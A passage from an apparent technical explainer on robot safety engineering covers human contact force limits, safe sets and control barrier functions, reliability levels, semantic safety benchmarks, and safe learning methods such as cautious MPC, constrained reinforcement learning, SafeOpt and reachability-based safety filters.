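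The complaint, quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, alleges that the company had no formal risk assessment or incident reporting when Gruendel arrived. It also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee, and that the company largely abandoned work on an emergency stop. Gruendel says that in a July 2025 impact test, the robot struck with twenty times the force needed to cause pain and more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. According to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), the test data are for the Figure 02 model, which the company has since replaced.

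### How hard a robot may touch a person

"Twenty times the pain threshold" could mean very different forces, because the threshold depends on the part of the body and on how the robot touches it. Engineers need limits in newtons, especially for robots that work without fences. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, explains that such robots may touch someone who reaches into their work area. The alternative is to keep a separation distance and stop the robot before contact.

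A 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, introduced contact limits for 29 places on the body. It distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part that cannot escape, from transient contact, in which the struck part can recoil. Its force limits apply to blunt contact and its pressure limits to edges and corners. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot installations, made the specification's method a requirement. The table of limits is in an informative annex, so the limits themselves are not mandatory.

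Some of the underlying data came from tests on 100 healthy adult volunteers in Mainz. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports the results for Germany's statutory accident insurers. Researchers pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against the volunteers, raising the force steadily to find where pain began. The median threshold was 15 N at the chewing muscle, with 80% of people between 9 and 26 N, and 58 N at the pad of the index finger. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force. The 12,047 measurements caused only 16 bruises, so the thresholds seem a safe limit for clamping healthy adults, but DGUV warns against applying them directly to sick people.

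The force limits in the 2016 specification came from older literature, and nobody had verified them on human subjects, according to Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*. The Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg therefore tested over 100 volunteers, using a pendulum for impacts. This is a selection of the resulting impact limits, with the stiffness of the body at each place:

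| Body part | Impact limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Temple | 80 | 35.6 |
| Forehead | 130 | 232.6 |
| Breastbone | 110 | 25.6 |
| Abdominal muscle | 80 | 1.7 |
| Back of the hand | 250 | 48.0 |
| Pad of the index finger | 410 | 66.5 |

The 2016 specification allows 140 N on a clamped chest and 280 N in an impact, so the measured limit for the breastbone is less than half the older one. The two are not strictly comparable, because the force a person can tolerate also depends on the size of the contact surface. The measured limits don't guarantee a painless impact, because they are set at the 75th percentile of the forces at which volunteers began to feel pain, and most volunteers would already have felt some at that level.

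A controller needs these forces in terms it can act on, such as speed. Treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k. In the collision, the energy of the relative motion, ½μv², compresses the spring until the force peaks at F, when the spring holds F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

The masses are those that effectively take part in the collision. For a robot arm with an effective mass of 5 kg and a chest of 40 kg, μ is 4.4 kg and the breastbone limit gives a maximum speed of about 0.33 m/s. If the arm picks up a 5 kg part, the maximum falls to about 0.24 m/s. The forehead has a higher force limit than the breastbone but is much stiffer, so with a head of 4.4 kg the unloaded arm would have to stay below about 0.18 m/s. Fraunhofer IFF (2019) noted that the existing rules did not allow any impacts to the head or neck.

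These speeds are rough estimates, and the team still has to measure the real contact with a device that imitates the body's stiffness. Behrens and Zimmermann warn that combining the new limits with the old stiffness values would give wrong results and could endanger people. The data come from working-age adults, and ISO 10218-2 does not cover places open to the public (ISO, 2025). A robot for a nursery or a care home therefore needs limits that are not in these tables.

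### Why a constraint is not yet a safe set

Suppose the braking cart is 0.5 metres from the wall and still moving at 2 m/s. A collision is already certain, even though the cart has not hit anything and so has broken no constraint.

Under full braking the speed after t seconds is v − at, so the cart stops after v/a seconds. In that time it travels

v · (v/a) − ½a(v/a)² = v²/(2a)

With v = 2 m/s and a = 2 m/s² this is 1.0 metre. From 0.5 metres away the cart hits the wall 0.3 seconds later at 1.4 m/s, even if the controller brakes as hard as it can. No other command stops the cart sooner, so the safe set consists of the states with

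h = d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

The derivative of h shows which commands are allowed. The distance shrinks at the rate v, and braking reduces the speed at the rate u, so h changes at the rate −v(1 − u/a). Anything less than full braking reduces the margin, which is harmless while h is well above zero. At h = 0, the only safe command for a moving cart is full braking, u = a. Safety filters use functions like h to determine when to override a policy.

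The safe set is accurate only if the model used to compute it is accurate. If the brakes respond 0.1 seconds late and slow the cart at only 1.6 m/s², the condition becomes d ≥ 0.1v + v²/3.2, which requires at least 1.45 metres at 2 m/s. A team that doesn't know the exact braking force can assume the lowest plausible value, just as the designer of a tube-based MPC controller allows for the largest expected disturbance.

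A fixed keep-out distance, such as one metre from a wall, is not enough, because a cart that reaches that line at 2 m/s cannot stop before crossing it. The designer has to check that from every state in the safe set, including those at its edge, some allowed command keeps the machine inside.

Most machines have no such one-line formula for the safe set. A computer can approximate the set by dividing the states into a grid and repeatedly removing every point from which all commands lead out of the set. With 100 values per variable, the cart needs 10,000 points and the cart-pole 100 million. A drone with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴, so designers use simpler models or settle for a smaller set that they can verify.

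### How reliable a safety function must be

A correct safe set protects nobody if the brake or its sensor has failed. Engineers measure this risk by PFHD, the probability per hour of a failure that leaves the safety function unable to act. The standard ISO 13849-1 divides it into five performance levels:

| Performance level | PFHD | Continuous operation per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
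| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The hazard list determines which level the function needs. The standard's risk graph leads to level e if the injury would be severe, people are often nearby, and they have little chance to escape. In the same situation, it leads to level d if they could usually get out of the way.

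*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, from the robot-controls maker KEBA, lists level d with a "Category 3" design as the minimum under the older edition. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function. The 2025 edition also accepts other routes, including one with a PFHD below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that rate, a thousand robots running around the clock would have about four dangerous failures a year. Each would lead to an accident only if someone needed the function before anybody noticed the fault.

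Designers reach such rates by combining redundancy with automatic checks. A brake circuit that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average has an 83% chance of failing over 20 years of continuous use without checks. With a second, independent circuit, there is still a 68% chance that both have failed by the end. The machine can also test both circuits every eight hours and stop when it finds a fault. If the test finds every fault, the brakes are lost only when both circuits fail within the same eight-hour interval, which happens at a rate of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

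Real tests miss some faults. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the tests detect, and ISO 13849-1 classes it as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. A single cause, such as overheating or a flooded cabinet, can also disable both circuits at once. If 2% of failures disabled both circuits this way, the example's rate would rise to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 250 times higher, however good the tests were.

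A software error can also make redundant computers fail together. Two computers running the same faulty neural network will make the same mistake, so duplicating a learned policy protects against a broken computer but not against bad training.

Learned policies also have much higher failure rates than these. In *What "Safe Robot" Means* (2026), Rachman, Lemon and Brady point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements a day. If only one mistake in a thousand were dangerous, the robot would make a dangerous mistake every ten days, a rate more than 9,000 times KEBA's figure of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Such a policy might still run the machine, but only with a separate safety function to catch its dangerous mistakes.

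### Harms that are hard to write as constraints

A robot arm pouring boiling water can stay within every limit on speed, distance and force and still scald a child who reaches for the cup. A constraint to prevent this would need to account for the water's temperature, the child and what the child is likely to do next, but the arm's state usually includes only its joint positions and velocities. A ban on pouring near people would be easy to write, but it would also prevent the robot from serving tea.

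Researchers use the term semantic safety for dangers that depend on what the objects and people in a scene are. Foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, can recognize many such dangers from words and images. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduces ASIMOV, a set of tests that measures how well they do this. It also evaluates "constitutions", rules of safe behaviour in ordinary language that developers put in the model's prompt. Amending the rules automatically can bring the model's answers closer to human judgments.

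*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) takes its dilemmas from science fiction. People choose which decisions they would want a robot to make, and the paper tests whether rules generated from the same literature lead a model to similar choices. This produces many unusual cases with little effort. But the rules and the tests come from the same kind of stories, so a good score is weak evidence that a model would choose well around kettles and children in real kitchens.

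A rule in a prompt influences a model but doesn't strictly limit what it can do, so it provides what Brunke and colleagues call Level I safety. Good answers on a benchmark don't show that a robot will notice a child in time. Research on humanoids has concentrated on other problems. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while work on standards lagged behind the technology.

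Engineers can often turn part of a semantic hazard into an ordinary one. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care-home resident in 2036 asking a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty". A valve that cannot deliver scalding water prevents the worst outcome, however the robot interprets "toasty". Similarly, a kettle robot could use a lidded container and keep to strict limits on speed and tilt, relaxing them only when its model reports with high confidence that no child is within reach. If the model failed to recognize a child but did not make such a report, the strict limits would stay in force. The dangerous error would be a high-confidence report that was false, and the team could test for that directly.

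## Training a controller that respects the limits

Once a team has expressed the limits as numbers, it can build them into training. The best method depends mainly on how well the team knows the machine's dynamics and whether the controller learns in simulation or on the machine itself.

### Learning the model and planning with caution

A team with roughly correct equations can keep them, learn only the errors in their predictions, and plan with a margin for the remaining uncertainty. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction an error bar.

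The user first chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the values at two points z and z′ should agree. A common choice is

k(z, z′) = s² exp( −(z − z′)² / (2ℓ²) )

Here s is the typical size of the unknown error, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the agreement fades with distance. Given a list of measurements y, the prediction μ and its variance σ² at a new point z are

μ = qᵀ (K + νI)⁻¹ y

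σ² = k(z, z) − qᵀ (K + νI)⁻¹ q

The list q holds the kernel values between z and each measured point, and the matrix K holds the kernel values between each pair of measured points. The variance of the measurement noise is ν, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, usually with the most weight on nearby ones. The error bar is narrow close to the data and widens to s far from it.

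Suppose the braking cart's team models how far the real braking departs from the nominal 2 m/s² at each speed. It expects errors of about 0.4 m/s² and sets the length scale to 0.5 m/s. A single test at 1 m/s, with measurement noise of 0.1 m/s², finds the brakes 0.3 m/s² weaker than nominal. The Gaussian process then gives:

| Speed (m/s) | Predicted braking (m/s²) | Standard deviation | Prediction minus two deviations |
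|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.72 | 0.10 | 1.52 |
| 1.5 | 1.83 | 0.32 | 1.18 |
| 2.0 | 1.96 | 0.40 | 1.17 |

A cautious planner would assume a deceleration of 1.52 m/s² at the speed where it has data, but only 1.17 m/s² at 2 m/s. If the brakes were that weak from 2 m/s down to a stop, the cart would need 1.7 metres to stop instead of 1 metre. A test at 2 m/s would narrow the error bar and let the cart brake later.

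MPC can use these error bars directly. At each step of its plan it predicts an average state and a standard deviation, and it tightens each limit b to

μ ≤ b − mσ

where m is the number of deviations in the margin. With a limit of 0.5 metres, a standard deviation of 0.05 metres and a margin of two deviations, the planned position must stay below 0.4 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a plan right at the tightened limit has a 2.28% chance of breaking the real one at that step. This is a Level II guarantee for one constraint at one step.

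Uncertainty grows along the plan because each state is predicted from one that is already uncertain. If the standard deviation reached 0.25 metres, the tightened limit would be zero and the machine could hardly move. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) reduces this growth by including a simple feedback law in the prediction, which accounts for the corrections the controller will make when the machine drifts off course.

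Hewing and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle whose linear model left out the water's nonlinear friction. The target pitch angle jumped to 30 degrees and later to 45, and the vehicle's pitch was not supposed to fall more than ten degrees below the target. An ordinary MPC controller with only the linear model broke this limit on both jumps. The cautious controller started without any data on the friction, learned during the run and kept to the limit better. They also used the method to race miniature cars, choosing a new command every 20 milliseconds, and report that it was faster and safer than a controller without the learned correction.

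Computation is the main practical obstacle, since the number of operations needed for each error bar grows with the square of the number of data points. A good nominal model helps because the Gaussian process then has less to learn. For the underwater vehicle, the correction depended on only two velocities. The method is a good choice when the equations are mostly right and the missing part depends on a few measurable quantities.

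### When the error bar is wrong

The formula for the variance depends only on where the team measured, not on the measured values y, so a surprising reading shifts the prediction without widening the error bar. If the team tested the cart on a dry floor and the floor is now wet, the error bar stays narrow around a wrong prediction. Discarding old data helps with slow changes, and the underwater vehicle's controller kept only its latest 30 points.

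The kernel can also be wrong. A long length scale amounts to assuming that braking changes gradually, which is false at the edge of an oil patch. Engineers often fit the kernel's settings to the data, but this is risky when the algorithm also chooses where to collect the data. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), the error bars may then fail to contain the true function, so the paper's robot experiments used settings fixed in advance.

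Planning several steps ahead introduces another error, because a normal distribution does not stay normal when it passes through nonlinear dynamics. Hewing and colleagues accept approximations "at the cost of strict guarantees" to make the computation fast enough. The approximation that needs the least computation ignores the link between errors in the state and errors in the model, which can make the controller overconfident. Brunke and colleagues note that such approximations can make the controller violate its limits more often than the stated probability allows.

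A simple check is to hold back some of the data and measure what share of the readings fall within two standard deviations of the prediction, which should be about 95%. The team should repeat this check for the fastest and most heavily loaded runs, because the overall share can be close to 95% even when the share near the limits is not.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

There may be no useful equations for how a robot moves on loose gravel. Constrained reinforcement learning can be used without them, as long as there is a way to run many trials and a signal that reports each violation of the limits.

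The mathematical framework for training a controller to respect limits is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and commands, the probability of each next state given the current state and command, a reward and a cost for each step, a distribution of starting states, and a cost budget b. J_R is a policy's expected total reward, and J_C is its expected total cost. The task is to maximize J_R while keeping J_C at or below b, as in Safety-Gymnasium.

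The most common solution turns the constraint into a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

L = J_R − λ (J_C − b)

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − b))

The step size η sets how fast the penalty weight λ changes. While the policy exceeds its violation limit, λ rises and each violation is penalized more. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 more reward but causes 0.2 more collisions per episode. The shortcut increases reward minus penalty as long as λ is below 50, so the policy should give it up once λ passes 50.

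Adjusting the penalty automatically avoids having to guess a fixed one. But the constraint holds only at the end of training, and only if training converges, so the policy may break it many times along the way. Brunke and colleagues describe a variant that limits how far each update can move the policy, which keeps it close to satisfying the constraint throughout training but takes more computation. They also observe that much of this research has been limited to fairly simple simulated tasks.

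Such a budget limits only the average, so a budget of 0.1 collisions per episode allows a collision in one episode out of ten. If each trip is an episode, a delivery robot that makes 200 trips a day could hit something 20 times a day and stay within the budget.

Discounting can weaken the limit further, because many algorithms give later costs less weight, as they do later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a collision at step 300 counts as about 0.05 of a collision, so a policy that collided at that step in every episode would still be within a discounted limit of 0.1.

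A stricter option is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. If each episode ends at its first collision and the worst tenth of episodes may average at most 0.1 collisions, collisions can still occur in up to one episode in 100, compared with one in 10 if the same limit applied to the average over all episodes.

I would use a cost budget for quantities where the average is what matters, such as energy use, motor heating or wear. For collisions with people, the budget can reduce the number of dangerous commands, but something else has to enforce the limit.

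### Warning signs during training

The multiplier λ often swings up and down instead of settling. Its update adds up past violations, much like the integral term of a PID controller, and can overshoot for the same reason. If the budget is 25, the current cost is 45 and η is 0.05, λ rises by 1 at every update. If the policy takes 20 updates to respond, λ will have risen by 20, which may push the cost far below the budget. λ then falls, the policy takes more risks, and the cycle starts again.

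A smaller η or more episodes per cost estimate usually helps. So does adding a term proportional to the current excess, as in a PID controller. Picking the final policy from a low point in such a cycle is risky because the low cost may have been luck. Fresh test episodes would show whether it was.

A very high λ early in training can make the policy over-cautious. The braking cart, for example, may learn to stop three metres from the wall and stay there, so it never collects the experience that would show it can safely go closer. Cautious MPC has the same problem when the error bars are so wide that the machine cannot go where it would gather new data. A low task completion rate is a sign of the problem in both cases.

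Violations also tend to cluster early in training, when the policy is poor and the penalty for violations is still low. Suppose a robot has 100 collisions in 1,000 training episodes, 90 of them in the first 100. The average over the whole run is 0.1 collisions per episode, but over the first 100 episodes it is 0.9. In simulation this hardly matters. On hardware the robot might break during those first 100 episodes, so the team should start from a policy that already works and report violations over time instead of as one average.

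### Learned safety layers

A safety layer sits between the policy and the motors during training. It takes the policy's command u_policy and finds the closest command that keeps the next state within the limits:

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to c + gᵀu ≤ 0

Here c is the predicted value of the constraint function without any command, and g is how much each part of the command would change that value. The problem is small enough to solve at every step. In one version that Brunke and colleagues describe, the designer supplies the constraint functions. In another, the software learns linear approximations of the functions from data, so it needs only a measurement of how close the machine is to each limit.

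Both versions look only one step ahead, which is too short for a machine with momentum. At 2 m/s, the braking cart travels 20 centimetres in a step of a tenth of a second. A layer that checks only whether the cart will hit the wall in the next step would intervene with 20 centimetres to go, but the cart needs a metre to stop. The layer works much better if it checks the stopping margin h = d − v²/(2a) instead of the distance. The filters that engineers add after training use the same principle.

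A safety layer suits limits on quantities that respond at once to the command, such as a motor's speed. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the functions c and g, so if they are learned from data, the layer may let unsafe commands through. The policy may also come to rely on the layer's corrections during training, so a team that removes the layer afterwards should test the policy again.

A safety critic is a second learned function that estimates the probability that a command will eventually lead to failure. The software rejects commands with a high estimate. One method trains the critic in simulation on simple labels of "failed" or "did not fail", then reuses it while the policy learns a related task. Another adds a learned recovery policy that takes over when the critic predicts danger. Brunke and colleagues put these critics at Level I because the estimate comes from a learned function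 that isn't backed by a model. Training the critic also requires examples of failures, so it is best to train it in simulation first.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training aims at robustness. One learner controls the machine, while a second learner chooses disturbances that make it fail. They take turns, with one held fixed while the other improves. In principle this solves

minimize over policies ( maximum over disturbances of the cost )

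Adversarial training needs a simulator and a decision about what the adversary may do, which largely determines the result. If the adversary can weaken the cart's brakes to 1.6 m/s², the policy should learn to start braking at least 1.25 metres from the wall when the cart is moving at 2 m/s. If the adversary can also delay the brakes by a tenth of a second, the distance grows to 1.45 metres. If it can disable them completely, no policy can stop the cart, and training may teach the policy nothing useful.

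Adversarial training gives no guarantee, even against disturbances the adversary was allowed to use, because the adversary may not have found the worst one. Training against a group of adversaries makes the policy harder for a new adversary to exploit. The policy can still be fragile against disturbances the adversary could not apply, as Yuan and colleagues found when they changed the pole's length.

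The main alternative to adversarial training is domain randomization, which varies the simulated machine at random instead of searching for the worst case. An adversary is more useful when failures come from rare combinations of events that random variation would seldom produce, such as a push that arrives just as a foot lands.

### Tuning a controller on the real machine

Some effects are too hard to simulate, so the team has to train the controller on the real machine, where exploration can do damage. No algorithm can make this safe without prior knowledge, because if the dynamics could be anything, any command could break the machine. The methods below therefore start from a controller that is already safe, even if it performs badly, and use data from the machine to extend that prior knowledge.

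SafeOpt does this for a controller with a few adjustable settings. It uses a Gaussian process to predict how well the controller will perform with each combination of settings, so it needs no model of the machine. The user sets a minimum performance, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It marks a combination as safe if the lower end of its error bar is above the minimum.
2. Among the safe combinations, it looks for those that might be the best, and those that could prove some of their neighbours safe if they do well.
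3. It tries the most uncertain of these on the machine and adds the result to the data.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes an algorithm that tuned two controller gains on a small commercial drone, one for position and one for velocity. It chose from 10,000 combinations, including some that were certain to cause a crash. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways. The search took 30 trials, and none fell below the minimum performance. The drone's response was poor with the starting gains and became smooth and fast with the final ones.

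According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, an ordinary search that always tries the most informative settings would have started with an unstable controller. A later experiment in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* tuned a more complex controller on the same type of drone. Without the safety constraint, the algorithm explored more widely and eventually tried an unsafe combination of settings.

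In theory, SafeOpt keeps all its trials safe with a probability the user chooses. The proof assumes that performance varies smoothly in the way the kernel describes, that the user knows a bound on its complexity, and that the starting settings are safe. The proof's error bars are very wide, so the drone experiments used a margin of two standard deviations instead. This roughly limits the risk of each trial, but not the risk of the whole search. If all 30 trials had been at the edge of that margin, each with an independent 2.3% risk, there would have been a 50% chance of at least one violation. The real risk was probably much lower, because many trials were well inside the safe region.

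Conditions can also change between trials, so gains that are safe with a full battery may not be safe with a nearly empty one. SafeOpt can include the battery level in its predictions, but it still needs at least one combination of gains known to be safe at that level. It is a good choice for improving an existing controller with a handful of settings, but it isn't practical for the thousands of weights in a neural network.

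### Expanding a safe region

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to neural networks. Its safety condition is that the machine must always be able to return to its target, so the method requires knowing the policy's region of attraction.

They find this region with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the lowest point of a bowl. The region consists of all states where v is at most some level C. If v falls at every step from any of these states except the target, a machine that starts in the region stays there and eventually reaches the target.

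The true next state is uncertain, so the algorithm uses a Gaussian process to predict it and requires even the pessimistic estimate to go downhill:

v(predicted next state) + L β σ < v(present state) − margin

In this condition, σ is the standard deviation of the prediction, β is the number of standard deviations, and L is the steepest slope of v. A computer can check only a grid of points, so the margin covers the states in between. The algorithm finds the largest level C that passes, tries the most uncertain command that will keep the machine inside the region it defines, updates the model and the policy, and checks again. The region grows as the error bars shrink.

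The experiment used a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it once it leaned too far. The algorithm's initial model underestimated the pendulum's mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the region the algorithm had certified as safe was much larger and still lay within the true safe region. The pendulum never fell during learning.

Ignoring the model's errors would have been dangerous on this kind of task. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), the supposedly safe region computed from a pendulum model with the wrong mass and friction included states from which the pendulum would fall. The estimate that allowed for the model's errors was conservative.

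The method needs a suitable Lyapunov function, accurate measurements of the whole state and a policy that is safe near the target. The grid is the biggest obstacle, because the number of points multiplies with every state variable. Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the theoretical error bars with two standard deviations, which weakens the guarantee so that it holds for each state separately rather than for the whole region at once. I would consider the method for small, unstable machines where a single fall is expensive, but a simulated pendulum is weak evidence that it would work on anything larger.

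### Testing a policy on many possible models

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a newer method that works without a grid in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It samples a set of dynamics models that fit what the team knows, and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within a slightly tightened budget in every model. For the braking cart, the brakes might decelerate it at 1.5 m/s² in one model and 1.9 m/s² in another, and the policy would have to stop the cart in both.

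The algorithm also has to keep learning, so it considers only safe policies that would visit enough uncertain states to be informative. It picks the one with the highest expected reward, and exploration ends when no safe policy would be informative enough. This requirement replaces the usual bonus for exploring, which someone has to balance against the reward by hand.

The guarantee depends on at least one sampled model being close to the real machine. The number of samples M that ensures this with probability 1 − δ is at least

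M = ln δ / ln( 1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)) )

where n is the number of state variables, B limits how far the real dynamics depart from the starting model, and φ grows as the required closeness increases. With n = 4, B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 5%, M is about 490,000. The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30. The authors found that far fewer samples than the theory requires were enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

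On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a cart-pole, the method stayed within its safety limit throughout training. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both. This comparison is more informative than the theorem because it isolates the benefit of testing many models.

Vignola and colleagues then tried it on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a barrier of tyres to reach a goal. The car received 60 commands a second, and its sensors and motors responded with a delay. To compensate, the controller also used recent measurements and commands, which brought its input to 45 numbers. This was too many for a Gaussian process, so the team used five neural networks as the possible models. They first trained the networks on 25,000 steps, about seven minutes of driving, recorded from a safe but suboptimal policy.

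The car then learned for 75 episodes, and the team repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The cost was the energy the car lost in collisions, and the budget deliberately allowed light contact with the tyres. The car's reward rose above that of the starting policy while its average cost stayed within the budget. The version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. "Safe" here meant no hard crashes on average, which is reasonable for a toy car among tyres but would not be if the car could hit a person.

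The neural network version has no proof. Even the version with a proof limits only the expected cost of each episode, so a single episode can exceed the budget. Its advantage over ordinary constrained reinforcement learning is that the limit applies from the first episode, provided the starting data are good enough. Someone had to reset the car between episodes. The method best suits a machine with plenty of recorded data and a simulator too poor to train in, where an occasional light contact does little harm.

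### Learning to walk without guarantees

Legged robots have also learned on hardware without any of these safeguards. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2015) cite experiments that tuned the gaits of walking robots with ordinary Bayesian optimization, the kind of search that SafeOpt makes safer. One experiment scored each gait by a two-legged robot's average speed over three runs. Such searches find good settings within a few experiments, but they often test unstable controllers early on.

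When the algorithm doesn't protect the robot from damage, the protection has to come from the robot's design and its surroundings. Small robots are easier to protect because they release less energy when they fall. A 12-kilogram four-legged robot with its body 30 centimetres off the ground releases at most about 35 joules, while a 70-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass at 90 centimetres releases about 620 joules. The small robot can fall hundreds of times on a padded floor, but one bad fall may disable the humanoid.

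Mats, low torque limits and a person at the stop button reduce the damage. An overhead tether can catch a larger robot, but it pulls on the body and changes the dynamics the robot is learning. The humanoid that flailed on its frame in 2025 may have been reacting to that kind of support.

Robot arms can use simpler rules. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) protects a learning robot with geometric rules instead of a cost budget or a learned shield. When the robot stops making progress, the software replays part of the human demonstration that is known to work. A geometric rule could, for example, keep the gripper inside a box above the table. This works for an arm because most of the danger is in particular places, whereas a walking robot can fall anywhere, including inside the permitted area.

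Most of these training protections will be gone when the robot goes to work. If a robot learns to walk on mats with few serious accidents, that is evidence that the mats were adequate for training. Its policy still needs separate safety evidence before the robot walks on concrete next to people.

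## Adding a filter that corrects unsafe commands

Training can make dangerous commands rare, but it can't prove that a network will never give one. A safety filter allows the machine to run without that proof by replacing unsafe commands with the nearest safe ones, as a safety layer does in training. For the braking cart, the whole filter is one inequality that an engineer can check by hand, while the policy it guards may have thousands of weights.

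A team can retrain or replace the policy without redoing the safety argument, as long as the filter can handle any command it receives. Safety then depends on the filter's mathematics and software, the model behind it, the sensors that measure the state, and the motors and brakes that carry out the corrected command. Brunke and colleagues point out that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. If the filter assumes better brakes than the cart has, the cart can hit the wall even if the proof is correct.

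*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) sorts safety filters into three families, based on control barrier functions, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and prediction. The families differ mainly in how much work the designer does in advance and how much the computer does at every control step.

### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

The cart's stopping margin is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance left over after full braking. A filter could wait until h reaches zero and then brake as hard as possible, but it would have nothing in reserve for a late measurement. A control barrier function filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit gets stricter as h gets smaller:

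ḣ ≥ −γh

The constant γ, measured per second, sets how fast the margin may shrink. Even if h falls as fast as this condition allows, it follows h(0)e^(−γt), which approaches zero without reaching it.

From here on, u stands for the cart's acceleration instead of its braking, so that the policy can also ask to speed up. Full braking is then u = −a, and the margin changes at the rate

ḣ = −v − vu/a

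Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives the filter:

u ≤ −a + aγh/v

Suppose the cart is 1.5 metres from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, with a = 2 m/s². It needs one metre to stop, so h is 0.5 metres. The policy outputs a constant acceleration of +1 m/s².

| γ (per second) | Command the filter sends (m/s²) | Margin h one second later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 18 cm |
| 4 | 0 | 9 mm |
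| 6 | +1 | 1 mm |

With γ = 1, the filter brakes hard immediately and the cart then creeps towards the wall. With γ = 6, the filter does not change the policy's first command but has to brake harder later. A low γ makes the task take longer and causes the filter to override many harmless commands, while a high γ reduces this interference but leaves less margin for delays and errors. The mathematical guarantee is the same for all three values, so the team has to choose γ based on what it knows about the real machine's imperfections.

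The same method works for machines with more states and commands. Write the dynamics as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is how the state changes without a command and g is the effect of the command. The gradient ∇h lists how much h changes with each state variable. The condition becomes

∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh

Once the sensors have measured the state, u is the only unknown, and the condition is linear in u. The filter then solves

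minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to that condition

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly. With several constraints, such as two walls and a speed limit, the program gets one linear condition for each. With a single constraint it doesn't need a solver. Let η be the left side of the condition minus the right side, worked out for the policy's command, and let b = gᵀ∇h be the effect of the command on ḣ. If η is at least zero, the command passes. Otherwise the filter sends

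u = u_policy − ηb/‖b‖²

For the cart with γ = 1, η is −2.5 and b is −1, so the filter subtracts 2.5 from the requested +1 and sends −1.5, as in the table.

The hard part is finding an h for which, everywhere in the safe set, some command within the machine's limits satisfies the condition. The cart's stopping margin works because full braking makes ḣ zero. The distance d alone would not work, because its rate of change is −v whatever the command, so the filter could not use the condition to determine how hard to brake. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, note that high-order barrier functions handle constraints of this kind and fit into the same quadratic program.

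### Playing against the worst disturbance

For machines without a simple formula for the stopping margin, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set numerically, by treating control as a game. The controller tries to keep the machine within its constraints, while an imaginary opponent chooses disturbances to break them. Let l(x) be the distance to the nearest violation, which is negative once the machine has broken a constraint. The value of the game is

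V(x) = max over controllers ( min over disturbances ( lowest l along the motion ) )

If V(x) is at least zero, the controller can keep the constraints from that state whatever the opponent does within its assumed strength.

For the cart, the opponent might be a person who can push it with an acceleration of up to 0.4 m/s². The worst case is a constant push towards the wall, which leaves 1.6 m/s² of braking. The value is then d − v²/3.2. At 1.5 metres from the wall and 2 m/s, it is 0.25 metres, half the margin without a push.

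On a real problem, a computer first sets the value at every point on a grid of states to l. It then repeatedly lowers each value to the best the controller could secure one short step later, until the values stop changing. At four bytes per point, the cart-pole's grid of 10⁸ points takes about 0.4 gigabytes. The state of the drone flying in a vertical plane has six dimensions, so with the same 100 points per dimension, its grid needs 10¹² points, or four terabytes. The computer also has to redo the calculation whenever the obstacles move.

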